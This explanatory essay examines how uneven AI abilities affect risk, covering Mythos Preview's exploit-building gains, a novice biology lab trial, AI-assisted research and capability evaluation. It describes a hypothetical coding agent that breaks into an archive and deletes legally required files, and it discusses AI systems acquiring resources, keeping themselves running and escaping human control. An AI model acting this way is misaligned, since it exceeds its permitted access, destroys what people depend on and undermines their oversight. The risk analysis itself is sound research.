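A system can be dangerous without being AGI, even if it can't appreciate music or remember a film. Hendrycks and colleagues name several kinds of dangerous AI that could arrive before AGI. One could engineer a virus capable of causing a pandemic, another could run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks, and a third could acquire resources and keep itself running indefinitely.

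Unevenness can make an AI system more dangerous. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay figure of Jewish legend that carries out orders without understanding their purpose. A system might be superhumanly good at coding but have little awareness of context. Suppose a company tells such an agent to free up storage space, and it works out how to get into the archive and delete every file that nobody has opened for five years. This follows the instruction, but it also destroys contracts that the company was legally required to keep. A less skilled agent might have failed to get into the archive.

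Unevenness may also reduce risk. A system with serious gaps may be unable to carry out a long plan across several fields without help, so people stay involved and have a chance to stop it. Morris and colleagues think such a system is arguably less likely to escape human control than one whose abilities are even. They present both effects as possibilities and call for research on which is larger.

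Gaps in an AI system's abilities reduce the risk of it acting by itself more reliably than the risk of people misusing it. The system's need for human help is a safeguard when the helper is a conscientious employee, but a much weaker one when the helper wants to cause harm. Suppose an attack requires two rare skills, and one would-be attacker in 1,000 has each skill, independently of the other. Only one in a million has both. If AI supplies one of the skills, one in 1,000 can carry out the attack, even though the AI can't do it alone.

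### Claude Mythos and software flaws

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, shows how uneven a model can be even within one dangerous field. Anthropic considered it so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus thought the model probably wasn't AGI, but that this didn't affect whether it could do harm.

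Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two skills. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit, which uses the weakness to make the program do something it shouldn't.

Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

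The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so people were also searching much more. If they searched about 3.6 times as much and the results rose in proportion, they could have reached the May figure with an older model.

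Other evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. Both save people time. The model raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write working exploits, which prove that a flaw is real.

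Mythos Preview's improvement at building exploits could matter more than a similar improvement across all skills. If models could already find many flaws, building exploits was the step that held attackers back. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos Preview became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

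A trial in biology had a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people without laboratory experience to work with or without language models. The models' help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory.

One explanation is that knowing what to do was not the main obstacle. A novice may read perfect instructions for growing cells and still contaminate them. The models could provide the knowledge, but the novices still had to do the physical work, and Morris and colleagues think this kind of gap keeps AI dependent on people. An attacker who works on a computer doesn't have this problem, because an AI system can run an exploit, see whether it works and try again. Developers can therefore also train this skill with automatic checks.

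The trial offers only limited reassurance about current risks. It used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a modest effect. The participants were novices, so the trial doesn't show how much AI would help someone who has laboratory skills but lacks specialist knowledge.

### Can a jagged AI speed up AI research?

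Faster AI research could make every other risk arrive sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Recursive AI" for a system that can do all of AI research and development by itself and so build much more advanced successors. A jagged system falls short of that, but it could still speed up the people it works with. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work which found that machine learning research is held back more by engineering than by ideas. If so, a model that is excellent at programming could help a great deal even if it rarely produced good research ideas.

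Researchers often call the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments "research taste". *TasteVal* (2026) tests part of this ability: how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Its eight new tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so a model can't score higher just by being a better programmer.

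The researchers recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent and limits on time and computing power. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, needing about 43 hours of computing for progress that took the best expert 100. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, each task may have had as few as two human attempts, so the best attempt from a larger group of experts might have been more efficient.

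Models do worse when they have to decide what to study. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave language-model agents a collection of papers, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers that people later published in 2026 from the same starting point. The agents fell well short of the human research communities. They were fairly good at finding the directions people would pursue, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap.

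The comparison assumes that the human choices were good. An agent with a better idea than anyone in the field would get no credit for it unless a person had published something similar. The result therefore shows that the agents choose differently from people, but it is weaker evidence that they choose worse.

Anthropic tested judgement of research quality more directly with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had judged which proposal in each pair was better, and Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with them 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time at its highest effort setting, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with only 92 pairs. Research ability is therefore uneven too, with models ahead of experts at running a series of experiments but apparently behind them at judging which projects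 are worth pursuing.

The companies' records give a mixed picture of how much this speeds up their work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

That percentage doesn't show how much time people save. If steering a change takes as long as writing it used to, and the other 12 per cent of changes now take no time, coding is about 14 per cent faster. If steering takes a tenth as long, coding is about eleven times faster. Even then, research as a whole would speed up much less, since coding is only part of it.

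In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He meant AI helping to build its successors, a much weaker condition than the one Hendrycks and colleagues set. His remark and the October report can both be true if AI's help only kept progress steady as research became harder, or if the effect was new. But an executive's comment in an interview is weaker evidence than the October report, which included measurements.

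METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 suggests a real acceleration, though the two companies may differ, and they use different indexes. If METR is right, AI sped up research while people were still directing it, so a company that waited for AGI before preparing for faster progress would have prepared too late.

### Testing the peaks and the floor

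Under their safety policies, AI companies mainly look for dangerous peaks, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking the floor as well. Most catastrophic plans need several abilities at once, and a rising floor may mean a system is becoming able to combine them. Morris and colleagues also expect a higher floor to make new dangerous peaks more likely. The correlations between benchmarks are consistent with this, but nobody has yet tested whether a rising floor predicts danger.

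A single summary number is a poor measure of AI risk. An average can stay the same while a dangerous ability improves and a harmless one declines. The jaggedness index has a similar problem because it falls whether a weak ability improves or a strong one gets worse, and those changes could have opposite effects on risk.

Detecting peaks in ability requires testing each step of a dangerous activity separately, because a combined score could have hidden the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. The tests also have to be hard enough to separate strong models. Epoch AI explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 partly because both scored close to the maximum on the available benchmarks. Others had seen results from an early version that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Trials like the one with novices measure what people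 can do with a model's help, which benchmarks can't.

Testing a model's floor means checking whether it can do easy things every time, finish long jobs and notice when an instruction makes no sense. Evaluators also need to use the best software, or harness, that people could connect to the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features. An evaluator who tried only the standard harness would have concluded that the model had a weakness that users could already remove by switching to the other.
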